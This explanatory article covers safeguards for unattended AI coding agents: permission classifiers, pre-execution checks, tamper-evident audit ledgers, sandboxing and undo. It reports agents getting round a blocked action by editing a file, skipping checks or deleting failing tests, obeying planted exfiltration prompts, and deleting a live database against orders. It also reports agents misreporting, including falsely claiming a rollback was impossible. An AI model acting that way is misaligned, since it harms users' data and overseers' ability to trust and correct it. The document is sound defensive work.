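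In the main example, the second stage removes about 806 false alarms and lets through about five more dangerous actions. That tradeoff is worthwhile for routine commands but may not be for actions that are hard to undo. An operator who expects 20 hard-to-undo actions in an evening could apply the first stage's stricter standard to them. If the 8.5% false-alarm rate holds for them, the operator would get fewer than two false alarms a night.

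### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually tries another approach, so a false alarm leads to one retry without involving the operator. A compromised or overeager agent could keep trying until an action got through, so auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and Claude Code goes back to asking the operator for approval.

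At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions, on average, to trigger 20 false alarms. If blocks were independent, three false alarms in a row would occur about once in 16 million attempts (0.004³). They are not independent, because an agent often retries much the same action, but a session that reaches either limit still deserves attention. According to Anthropic's documentation, a common innocent cause is that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems.

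The limit works differently when nobody is present. Anthropic originally ended an unattended run that reached it, but according to the current documentation, the blocked action does not run and the agent keeps working. An operator who goes to bed during a run therefore can't rely on repeated blocks to stop it.

If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action, so this check fails closed, whereas ordinary hooks fail open by default.

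### Later figures and outside tests

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands it had planted in a study of paid testers. Most of the testers had approved the commands. Auto mode's classifier performed as well late in a session as at the start. The safety company Apollo Research also tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of Apollo's attacks, down from 12%, and some of the improvement was on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

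Two other results from the same article are weaker evidence. Among sessions that a safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may also have worked differently. In another test, none of 720 attacks through planted instructions succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode. With the permission checks switched off, the average success rate was only 0.09%, so the models resisted nearly all of these attacks without the classifier.

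Willison agrees that the check is better than asking people to click constantly, but points out that 11% of the planted commands would still have gone through and asks for more independent confirmation. Ji, Li and colleagues had run such a test in April (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026), and the results were much worse. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests to delete branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The user's aim is clear in each, but the exact target or the acceptable risk often is not. For example, the agent may have permission to cancel one job while a similarly named job belongs to someone else.

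The agent attempted 142 unsafe actions, and auto mode let 115 of them through. Of those 115, 51 never reached the classifier. In one session, the classifier blocked a command to cancel another person's job, but the agent could get the same result by editing the file that listed the jobs. Auto mode allowed that edit without sending it to the classifier because the file was in the project folder. Ji and colleagues do not think the agent was trying to evade the check, since it used whatever tool was available. The classifier missed 64 (70.3%) of the 91 unsafe actions it did examine, and it blocked 31.9% of the safe actions it examined.

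The miss rates from these tests vary enormously:

| Tester | Actions tested | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research | Synthetic attacks, after strengthening | 7% |
| Anthropic | Clearly dangerous planted commands | 11% |
| Anthropic | Real cases of an agent going too far | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues | Unsafe actions after ambiguous requests | 81% |

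Ji and colleagues stress that their figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. They tested one model, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since. The results still fit how the classifier works. Sending a password file to a stranger is dangerous whoever asked for it, whereas cancelling a job is dangerous only if it is the wrong job, and the list that would settle the question is among the information the software removes. Operators can respond by naming targets exactly and keeping files that control live systems out of the folder where edits go ahead automatically.

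### Judging what a command does

A classifier that reads a command may not be able to predict what the command will do. `make clean` normally deletes temporary files that a program can rebuild, but the project's Makefile defines what the command deletes. Wu and colleagues give one example in which it deletes only those files and another in which it deletes the source code and its entire history.

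Caper therefore runs the command before judging it. It saves a copy of the agent's isolated environment, runs the command there without network access, and records which files changed and which connections the command attempted. A model judge receives a short report of these effects along with the user's request. If it approves, the changes stay. If it objects, Caper restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason.

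Wu and colleagues tested this on 682 tasks with various dangers and on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool deleted or overwrote a file. Each of the 102 had a matching task with the same request and command but a harmless tool, which made false alarms easy to count.

| | Harm, 682 varied tasks | Harm, 102 tasks with a hidden danger | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
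| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper, as a hook in Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper, in the researchers' own harness | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

On the hidden dangers, auto mode prevented harm in about nine more tasks than no check, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers ran auto mode's classifier on GPT-5.6 Luna instead of Anthropic's usual model, so the result may understate how well it normally works. They also designed both Caper and the set of hidden dangers. The third row is the fairest comparison with auto mode because it uses the same agent, judge and harness.

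A separate experiment shows why the report of effects helps. When Caper's judge had only the conversation and the command, it blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, because nothing in the text distinguished them from the dangerous versions. Asking a model to predict the effects lowered harm to 3.9% but left false alarms at 61.8%. With observed effects, false alarms fell to 1.0% and harm was 7.8%. Approval typically took about three seconds.

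The method can't test an action that takes effect only outside the isolated environment. An operator can rehearse a database migration, but not the publication of a report. A malicious program could also detect the rehearsal and behave well until it ends, a kind of attack that Wu and colleagues did not test.

### Errors that every judge accepted

The New York lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review, and it still contained 14 invented cases. Repeating a review helps little if each reviewer tends to overlook the same things. Mei and Douglas found two errors in their mathematical statements that every model judge they tried had accepted.

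In one case, an agent had translated a statement about the zeros of a function, the points where its value is zero. The source listed the zeros by distance from the origin, but the translation ordered them by one coordinate. That ordering was impossible, so the translation's assumptions contradicted one another. Anything can be proved from contradictory assumptions, so the statement was provable but worthless. An exact check found the fault by replacing the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder. The proof still worked, so it had never depended on the conclusion.

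The second error was in the original text, and the translation reproduced it faithfully. The text claimed that a single constant C would limit a certain error for every function of a given type. The numerical check tried the function eᶻ, for which the claim requires

```
|z| ≤ C|z|²,  and therefore  C ≥ 1/|z|
```

As z approaches zero, 1/|z| grows without limit, so no constant can work. The judges had mostly compared the translation with the source, and the two matched. A citation check has the same weakness, because it can pass a sentence that the cited article supports even when the article is wrong.

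Mei and Douglas also tested the combined method on 471 statements, 289 of which were wrong. GPT-5.5 alone accepted 28 of the wrong statements, and the combined method accepted 5. The improvement can't be credited entirely to the exact checks, because the combined method also had one model translate each statement back into English for another to compare. It was also stricter, rejecting 45.1% of the correct statements compared with 17.6% for GPT-5.5 alone. On another set of statements, however, all 76 alarms raised by the numerical check identified real faults. An operator who already has one model judge will probably gain more from a check that works differently than from a second judge of the same kind.

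### Agents that satisfy the check and people who ignore it

In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, Caper blocked a database migration that would also have deleted three tables. The agent received the reason, made a backup, ran only the safe part, and finished the task. But an agent can also get past a check without fixing the problem, for example by replacing a banned phrase with a synonym or deleting a failing test. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent's deployment failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped it. Training a model to pass a particular check may reinforce such workarounds. Keeping the tests and rules where the agent can't edit them prevents the crudest workarounds, and comparing each repair with the previous version can reveal others.

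A check catches only errors that someone thought to describe. Anthropic's documentation shows that its list of blocked actions has grown between versions, and recent additions include posting a link that itself contains private data. The classifier also enforces limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push", but it rereads the conversation each time, so a limit can disappear if compaction removes the message, much as Summer Yue's instruction apparently did. The documentation recommends a fixed rule for anything that must be guaranteed.

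False alarms can also bring back the approval fatigue that the pipeline was meant to relieve. About half of the 81 alarms in the illustrative example are false, and an operator who had to review all of them might start releasing held items without reading them. Most alarms should therefore go back to the agent, and only those about hard-to-undo actions should wait for a person.

Even when every check passes, an important decision should stay in the morning queue. Anthropic describes its auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". At 1 a.m. the pipeline can confirm that every source in the report exists and that the tests passed on the right version, but the operator should decide after a night's sleep whether the report's argument is sound and whether to publish it.

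## Audit ledgers

An operator who leaves a report in the morning queue needs a record that lasts overnight. An audit ledger keeps that record outside both the agent's context and the operator's memory.

An audit ledger shows what work is unfinished, gives gates a record to check before an action, and lets people work out afterwards what happened. The first two uses can prevent a lapse. People usually keep logs for the third, which helps only once something has gone wrong.

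To find unfinished work, software can search the ledger each morning for entries that lack a sequel:

```
open items = requests with no decision
           + approvals with no recorded result
           + refusals that nobody has revisited
           + exceptions past their expiry date
```

*RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) describes a platform at the Chinese technology company Tencent that uses saved records in a similar way. Its agents help staff run recommendation systems. When a run needs approval, the software saves the run's state in a database and shuts the process down. Once a person answers on a card in the company's chat program, the software reads the saved state and continues from the same step. The card also records who approved which action and when. The paper reports only an eight-day pilot of the cards with 16 runs, which is too little to show whether people forget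 less when they use them.

### What an entry contains

Suppose that at 1:04 a.m. the operator skips the backup check and lets the agent delete a folder. A useful entry would look like this:

| Field | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 01:04:12, by the server's clock | Puts events in order |
| Actor | Agent session 31, started by the operator | Separates the agent's actions from the person's |
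| Exact action | Delete the folder `old-exports`, 412 files | "Cleaned up files" could mean anything |
| Evidence shown | The file list, and a warning that the last backup was nine days old | Shows what the person could have known |
| Rule version | "Backup before deletion", version 6 | The rule may have changed since |
| Decision | Operator skipped the check, reason "not needed" | Separates an exception from a pass |
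| Result | 412 files gone at 01:04:20 | An approved action can fail or do something else |

The software should write the decision to the ledger before the action and the result after it, as separate entries. If the computer crashes in between, the approval appears without a result among the open items the next morning. If the software can't write the first entry, the gate should block the action.

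The result recorded in the ledger must come from the system that changed, because settings and status labels can be wrong. Deng and colleagues' audit of approval gates included a workflow that recorded rejected items as "Approved". At Tencent, a comparison of settings with their effects found an item whose actual weight in the recommendations was 67 times lower than the value on the operators' screen.

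The harness, not the agent, must write all of these fields, because the agent's account can leave out a step or invent one. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) likewise presents a design for approvals in which the language model never supplies the list of steps a process went through. An agent's explanation can still be worth keeping, in a separate field marked as the agent's own words.

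The agent should also be unable to edit the ledger afterwards. Even without a bad motive, an agent told to free disk space might delete old log files. If the agent runs under the operator's own account, file permissions offer little protection, so changes to the ledger need to be detectable.

### Linking entries with a hash chain

A hash function turns any text into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and a change of one character gives a completely different one. A hash chain calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash:

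```
h(i) = H(h(i-1), entry i)
```

H is the hash function and h(0) is an agreed starting value. Three entries from the operator's night might give the following chain, shown with invented hashes that are much shorter than real ones.

```
h(1) = H(h(0), "00:47  merge refused, 2 tests failed")            = a41c
h(2) = H(h(1), "01:04  old-exports deleted, backup check skipped") = 77e0
h(3) = H(h(2), "01:12  report held until morning")                 = e3d8
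```

Now suppose someone changes "skipped" to "passed" in the second entry. Anyone can recalculate the chain and compare it with the hashes in the file:

| Entry | Hash in the file | Hash recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a41c | a41c |
| 2 | 77e0 | 1b95 |
| 3 | e3d8 | 5f02 |

The mismatch starts at the edited entry. Replacing 77e0 with 1b95 in the file doesn't hide the edit, because the third hash then fails the comparison.

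The chain alone can't reveal two other changes. If someone deletes the third entry, the first two still match their hashes, and the held report disappears from the morning list. Someone who can write to the file can also change "skipped" to "passed" and recalculate every later hash, which leaves a valid chain with a false history. A digital signature would stop an agent from doing this if the agent can't read the signing key, but it wouldn't stop the person who holds the key.

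The operator can detect both changes if the software has already sent the number of entries and the latest hash, "3, e3d8", to a place that neither the agent nor the operator's everyday account can alter, such as a colleague's inbox. The shortened file has two entries instead of three, and the rewritten one ends in 5f02 instead of e3d8. This small copy proves that the history changed, but the operator needs a full copy of the entries to restore it.

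The copy protects only entries that existed when the software sent it. If the software sends it at midnight, all three entries in the example remain exposed until the next night. Sending the latest hash after every entry takes almost no extra work, so there is little reason to wait.

### Proofs from a log that nobody trusts

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that the computer keeping the log may falsify it, for example because its administrator is dishonest. Whoever adds an entry receives a signed hash covering the whole log so far and immediately passes it to outside auditors. The auditors later request proof from the computer that nothing covered by those hashes has changed. They also compare hashes with one another, since the computer could show each of them a different history. The scheme requires at least one honest auditor.

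Proving that an entry belongs to a hash chain takes a lot of data, because the keeper has to supply something for every later entry. In Crosby and Wallach's example of a log with 80 million entries, the proof for one randomly chosen entry might take 800 megabytes. Their design reduced this to 3 kilobytes.

They did this with a Merkle tree, in which software hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs until only one remains. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates the idea with four records:

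```
                top hash
              /          \
        hash of 1,2    hash of 3,4
          /    \         /    \
       hash 1 hash 2  hash 3 hash 4
          |      |       |      |
      entry 1 entry 2 entry 3 entry 4
```

Changing any entry changes its hash and every hash above it, including the top hash. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the keeper supplies the entry, the hash of entry 4 and the combined hash of entries 1 and 2. The auditor uses these to calculate the top hash and compares it with the one received earlier. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of 80 million entries needs about 27. The keeper can prove in a similar way that today's tree still contains everything in yesterday's, and this proof fails if the log has been shortened or rewritten.

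An operator working alone hardly needs a hash tree, because rechecking a whole year's hash chain should take seconds. Two hundred entries a night make 73,000 a year, and the 2007 desktop computer that Crosby and Wallach used could add about 38,000 entries a second to a tree, not counting the signatures. A tree is more useful when an outsider, such as a client who wants proof that someone approved a particular release, has to verify one entry without reading the rest.

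Neither structure prevents tampering or shows whether an entry was true when the software wrote it. Tampering goes unnoticed if nobody checks the hashes. Crosby and Wallach show that a keeper who knows no auditor will examine a certain hash can roll back the log, replace an entry and carry on. They conclude that every hash needs some chance of being audited. The operator's machine should therefore compare the hashes automatically each morning, so that the operator doesn't have a sixth duty to remember.

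### Why "Alice approved" authorises nothing

Most approval records only describe a past event. A log line such as "Alice approved" doesn't record which version of the change Alice saw, which rules applied, or which route the work took afterwards. If the agent added a commit ten minutes later, the line is still true, but the approval doesn't cover the new code.

This mattered less before agents because, as Bindschaedler and colleagues point out, the person who approved a merge on GitHub usually also held the login that carried it out. Now an agent may hold the login while a person reviews the change on another screen, so the merge can go ahead without the review.

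Their remedy, the guarded commit, makes the approval record a condition of the action. The software writes the record to the ledger first. A small program called an adapter then compares the record with what is about to happen, and only the adapter has the credentials for the action. It checks four conditions:

1. The steps that actually ran include the approval required for that route. An approval from a different route doesn't count.
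2. The decision used the version of the rules, and the state of the ledger, that the software fixed when the process began.
3. The item about to go out has the same hash as the item that the reviewer approved. If the reviewer edited it, the record contains the hashes of the original, the edit and the result, and only the result can go out.
4. If the software reused an earlier decision or applied an automatic rule instead of asking someone, the reuse or the rule passed its own tests.

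The adapter blocks the action if any condition fails. Suppose the operator approves the report at 8:30 a.m. and the agent corrects a heading at 8:35. The correction changes the hash, so the third condition fails and the operator has to review the report again. This is a nuisance when only a heading has changed, but the adapter can't distinguish a corrected heading from a changed conclusion.

The adapter accepts each decision only once per process, so one click can't publish five reports. If the connection fails after the software has written the record, the adapter retries with a label derived from that record. A receiving system that recognises the label can ignore the duplicate.

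Bindschaedler and colleagues compared this design with existing tools and found none that checks all four conditions without extra work. For instance, GitHub's protected branches tie an approval to the text of the change, but not to the evidence the reviewer saw or the version of the rules. That may be enough for an operator who mainly worries about changes made after approval. Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that their design adds little for teams that already have equivalent records and checks. The design also depends entirely on credential confinement.

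### Reusing an earlier decision

Guarded commits let software reuse an earlier decision only if the version of the rules is the same and the reviewer who made the decision still has the authority to make it. The new case must also match the old one exactly after the software removes differences that don't matter, such as the order of files in a change. For code, this means the same project, edit and test results.

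When everything matches, the software writes a new entry that links to the original decision. The link must lead to a person's decision or an approved automatic rule, not to another reused decision. Unlike a standing "don't ask again" setting, the entry lets anyone reading the ledger later see that nobody reviewed this particular case and which earlier decision it relied on.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this on 271,035 records of past reviews from three public collections. The records cover code changes written by agents, machine translations that volunteers corrected for Wikimedia projects, and a writing assistant's suggestions to its users. For each record, they calculated whether software could have skipped the review and whether the software's answer would have matched the person's recorded decision.

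| | Code changes | Translations | Writing suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 33,056 | 236,532 | 1,447 |
| Reviews skipped by reuse alone | 0.9% | 16.8% | 72.0% |
| Records with a different answer | 0.04% | 5.3% | 27.6% |
| Reviews skipped by reuse and automatic rules | 8.5% | 25.0% | 72.0% |
| Records with a different answer | 0.1% | 10.6% | 27.6% |

Exact reuse saves almost no work on code, because the same change rarely comes up twice. On writing suggestions it skips most reviews, but about 38% of the skipped reviews would have produced an answer different from the reused one. Exact matching evidently missed much of what people based their decisions on. A different answer isn't necessarily wrong, since people can reasonably make different choices about the same sentence.

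In the translation results, the researchers could trace the added disagreements to one automatic rule because each ledger entry names the rule behind it. This rule let short passages through without review if they came from low-risk sources and passed checks on vocabulary and structure. It skipped another 8.2% of reviews, and in about 63% of those the person had made a different decision. A search for typical patterns suggested that people had often smoothed clumsy sentences or moved phrases, which the rule's checks didn't cover, but these patterns explained only 13.8% of the disagreements among skipped reviews.

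The researchers did all of this on stored data. They didn't run guarded commits in a working system or compare them with an ordinary approval process. The public records contain no proof of the reviewers' authority, so the researchers had to invent it. The program that looks for missing approval steps made no errors on 999 artificial plans, but those plans contained only the three kinds of fault the researchers had put there. Recalculating the stored item's hash gave the recorded value for all 252,386 records that had such an item. The work therefore shows that software can build and check such records, but not how many bad actions they would stop.

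### How many entries to read

A gate can check every entry it needs, but a person can read only some of them. If a share p of the entries contains an error and someone reads n entries chosen at random, the chance of seeing at least one error is

```
1 - (1 - p)^n
```

For errors in 1% of entries and a 95% chance of seeing one, this gives

```
1 - 0.99^n ≥ 0.95
n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1
```

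so the reader needs 299 entries. A quick estimate is three divided by the error rate.

| Share of entries with an error | Entries to read for a 95% chance | Chance of seeing one in 30 entries |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 96% |
| 5% | 59 | 79% |
| 1% | 299 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3% |

Checking 299 entries at half a minute each takes about two and a half hours. The calculation also assumes that the reader recognises every error, and someone who notices only half of them must check 598 entries. A small ledger requires slightly fewer than 299. For example, 258 are enough if 10 of 1,000 entries are wrong.

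Finding no errors in a random sample of 299 entries means that the error rate is probably below 1%, but the sample can easily miss a single disastrous error. If only one entry in a ledger of 10,000 records a leaked password, the sample will include it only about 3% of the time.

Sampling therefore suits faults that recur, such as a rule that is too broad, and works best when the operator samples each rule separately. If someone had freshly reviewed five of the passages that the translation rule skipped, the chance of at least one disagreement would have been about 99% (1 - 0.37⁵). A sample of the whole ledger would mix those passages with thousands of other cases.

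A person working alone can sensibly read every entry about a deletion, a publication or a skipped check, plus a few random entries from each automatic rule. Software should pick the random entries after the work is done. People tend to pick entries they remember, and those are rarely the ones where they missed something.

### Logging duties in the EU

The European Union's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (*Article 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The logs must help people identify risks and significant changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use.

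The duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, which EUR-Lex publishes in full, postponed them:

| Type of high-risk system | Examples | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | Recruitment, credit checks, education, border control | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I, or their safety components | Medical devices, toys, lifts | 2 August 2028 |

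Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed and advises companies not to count on another extension. A system already in use before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Article 19, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the company that provides a system to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same requirement for the organisation that uses the system. Users must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

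The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* explains that what a log should contain under the Act depends on the system's purpose and risks. The Act lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 12 doesn't mention hash chains or any other protection against tampering.

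These rules probably don't apply to an operator who publishes a report and maintains an ordinary program, but they probably do apply to one who uses an agent to rank job applicants. For organisations that the rules cover, IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that an organisation chart doesn't prove oversight. It recommends evidence of who reviewed the system, what authority they had, what would make them intervene, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

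### A recorded click is not a review

Even a complete and untampered ledger can prove only that someone using a certain login clicked Approve while certain information was on the screen, not that they read it. If the agent has access to the operator's account, the ledger can't even prove that a person clicked. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe a similar limit of guarded commits, which establish that a decision followed the rules but not that it was correct.

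An audit ledger can rule out a careful review more reliably than it can confirm one. If someone approves a 3,000-word report three seconds after it appears, the timestamps show that nobody read it in that time. If the approval comes after twenty minutes, the reviewer might have read the report carefully or been away from the desk. Ontario's hospitals recorded almost perfect use of the surgical checklist, but patient outcomes were much the same as before. Planting errors and recording whether reviewers catch them gives better evidence of attention.

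If managers treat ledger entries as proof of care, staff will produce tidy entries, an example of Goodhart's law. A reviewer who sees that three people have already approved something may also look less closely. The ledger should therefore use plain labels for recorded actions, such as "Clicked Approve after 3 seconds" instead of "Reviewed", because the software can't detect whether someone reviewed the work.

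Rules about record-keeping have the same weakness. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) survey research on agents that run computer networks and cloud services. They propose duties for each level of authority, including the evidence and audit records required before an agent may change anything. But they add that listing these duties in a document doesn't enforce them. They also find that evidence of safety is fairly strong for agents that only read and diagnose, and much thinner for those that change live systems, where a good record matters most.

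### Private data in a permanent record

To show what a reviewer saw, the ledger has to store a copy of it, which may include customer files, private emails or the contents of a leaked password file. A thief who copies the ledger gets all of it. The time stamps also show when and how fast a person works.

Removing data from the ledger is difficult because the hashes are designed to expose deletions. One solution is to store the evidence separately in encrypted form and put only its hash in the chain, so the operator can delete the evidence without breaking the chain. If the data is short and predictable, such as a phone number, someone could recover it from its hash by trying every possible value. Adding a long random value before hashing prevents this, as long as the operator deletes that value along with the evidence.

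Crosby and Wallach offer another method for Merkle trees, in which each entry has a label and each node records the highest label below it. In their example, the labels are sums of money. The log's keeper may delete all transactions under $4 and can prove to an auditor that they deleted no larger ones. An operator could give routine entries the label 0 and give deletions, publications and skipped checks the label 1, then delete only the entries labeled 0 after an agreed period.

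The AI Act's six-month retention period is a minimum, and data protection law can override it. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* treats the period as a baseline for an organisation's deletion schedule. Software should carry out the deletions, whatever period the operator chooses. After the evidence is deleted, the ledger can still show that someone approved the deletion of `old-exports`, but nobody can check whether the screen showed the warning about the nine-day-old backup.

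## Containment, undo and several safeguards together

The ledger can show that the operator let the agent delete `old-exports` at 1:04 a.m., but it can't restore the 412 files. Every gate and check misses something, so an operator also needs ways to limit the damage from a miss. Containment limits what an agent can reach, and undo reverses what it has changed. Neither requires anyone to spot the danger beforehand, but undo works only if someone notices the damage while it can still be reversed.

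| Measure | How it works | Lapse it makes cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox and narrow permissions | Limit the files, servers and accounts within the agent's reach | Allowing a command that would send a password out |
| Snapshot | Saves a copy of the files at one moment | Deleting a folder without making a backup |
| Staged changes | Keep changes apart from the real files or the live program until someone accepts them | Accepting the agent's work before running the tests |
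| Soft deletion | Hides data for a set period before erasing it | Deleting the wrong database |
| Delayed sending | Holds a message or report for a set period | Publishing with an unchecked source |

### What agents damage, and how much comes back

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the broadest picture of what needs protecting, drawing on 290 public reports of agents misusing files from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issue pages, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts, and 11 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. They classed 158 reports as confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks, and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

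Of the 207 reports of harm or attacks, 44% involved overwritten or corrupted files, 39% deletions and 17% leaked secrets. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project folder. Where the outcome was known, 31% of users recovered their data easily, 29% with considerable effort, and 40% lost some or all of it for good. People are more likely to post about a serious loss than about a file they quickly restored, so the 40% probably overstates how often data is permanently lost in ordinary use.

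The user's review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved a prompt that gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. A rested operator would have learned little more from such a prompt than a tired one.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

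A sandbox is a limit, enforced by the operating system, on which files and servers a program can use. In Claude Code's version, the agent's commands can change files only in the project folder and connect only to approved servers. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why both limits are necessary. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send private files out. Without the file limit, it could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

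Commands inside the boundary run without an approval prompt, which cut prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. At that rate, an evening that would have had 100 prompts would have 16. Anthropic doesn't report how the number of accidents changed, though.

The main benefit of containment for the operator is that a command sending a password to an unknown server fails even after a careless click. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a security exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt, and the employee ran it. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with instructions to read a file of cloud passwords and post the contents to an outside address. The agent followed those instructions in 24 of 25 repeats. A check that compares actions with the user's request would not catch this, because the user supplied the request. A limit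 on network access would have blocked the transfer, and a limit on file access would have kept the agent from reading the passwords.

Approving a server permits everything that anyone can do through it. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has to contact Anthropic's servers, so its sandbox had them on its approved list. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload the user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers. Anthropic now blocks such requests unless they carry the session's own key. An operator who approves a code hosting service faces a similar risk, because an agent could put a password in a public project there.

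Anthropic also warns that an agent can still alter a project folder the sandbox lets it write to. Narrower permissions help, and Claude Cowork can open a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The last setting would have prevented the deletion of `old-exports`, but it would not have stopped an agent from overwriting the files in it.

Tight boundaries also block legitimate work. In the damage reports, sandboxes stopped test suites and program builds from running, and repeated offers to run the failed command outside the sandbox led some users to turn it off.

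### Staging and reversing changes

Git already lets an operator undo many edits, but it tracks only the files someone has added to it. Projects usually exclude password files and large data files, and the agent can delete the folder that holds the history. The researchers behind the damage study therefore built YoloFS, a file system that covers every file within the agent's reach. It works as follows:

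1. The agent runs a command. YoloFS puts new and changed files in a separate store and leaves the originals alone. To the agent, the changes look real.
2. After the command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and lists what the command created, changed or deleted.
3. If the list looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can also reverse a mistaken return.
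4. At the end, the operator applies the remaining changes to the real files, discards them, or leaves them for later. The agent can't make that choice.

Once the agent has read a secret, nobody can undo that, so YoloFS asks the operator for permission before the agent opens a sensitive file and denies access if the operator doesn't answer. The request names the file rather than the command, and a saved answer applies to every command that accesses that file. YoloFS also records each change and each denied access, so the operator has less to record.

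The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which a routine command, such as one that checks code for faults, secretly deleted or overwrote files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the remaining three, it mistook the damage for normal behaviour. For example, one deployment script copied the source folder and then deleted the original.

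The real files survived in all 11 tests because, by design, nobody had applied the changes yet. In the last three cases, an operator who accepts everything at 1 a.m. would still lose the files. Staging lets the operator leave the changes overnight and review them after sleeping.

The projects contained only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made surprises easy to spot. YoloFS did not reduce harm in the outside test of 682 tasks described earlier, which relied on the agent to reverse damage. In its makers' test of 112 routine tasks, it reduced interruptions from 0.9 to 0.4 per task, and agents completed 99% of the tasks, compared with 98% without it.

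### Soft deletion and delayed sending

Railway, a company that hosts programs and databases, gave customers 48 hours to reverse a deletion made in its dashboard, but deletions made through an older API, an interface for programs, erased data at once. In April 2026, a customer's agent working on an unrelated problem found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the customer's machine and used it to delete the live database through that API. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token gave access to the whole account, although Railway offered narrower ones, and that the company later recovered the data. Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026) that the 48-hour period now applies to API deletions too.

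An undo window therefore has to cover the routes agents use, which often differ from the ones people click through. It also has to last until someone is likely to look. If an operator deletes something at 1 a.m. on Saturday, a 48-hour window closes at 1 a.m. on Monday, before anyone is back at work.

Restoring data can also destroy data. At Railway, restoring a backup removes all newer backups. The company reduces this risk by staging the restoration, so that the old data stays in place and nothing changes until the customer confirms.

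Delayed sending applies the same idea to messages and publications. The operator clicks Publish at 1:10 a.m., and the report goes out at 9 a.m. unless someone cancels it. A one-minute delay is enough to catch slips that people notice as they click, such as a wrong recipient. Catching an invented citation requires a delay long enough for somebody to check the sources. The mistake still goes out if nobody looks during the delay, so a reminder at 8:30 a.m. to review the outbox would help.

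### What recovery depended on at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted the live database nine days into the project. The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters, but the freeze existed only as text instructions to the agent. SaaStr also had not realised that the app used the same database for testing and live data.

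The agent then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature could not restore the database. LatestLY reproduces his posts from 18 July, in which he first repeats that claim and then reports that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) instead reports that he recovered the data manually, but it also reports that the agent had misinformed him.

The recovery depended on copies that existed before the accident. Neon, whose database technology Replit used, describes how Replit saved the code and data of every version as a checkpoint. The recovery also depended on Lemkin trying the rollback after the agent had called it impossible. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory guide already said that a rollback covers the database, and Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim. Challenging an agent is harder at 1 a.m., so an operator should write down the recovery steps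 in advance and keep them outside the agent's control.

Vanlightly argues in *Remediation* that whatever misled an agent into doing damage can also prevent it from repairing the damage. In his example, Google's Gemini agent tried to create a folder, failed, and treated the attempt as a success. It then destroyed a user's files by moving them one by one to the nonexistent folder, and afterwards could not find them to restore them. Recovery should therefore rely on a mechanism that works without the agent.

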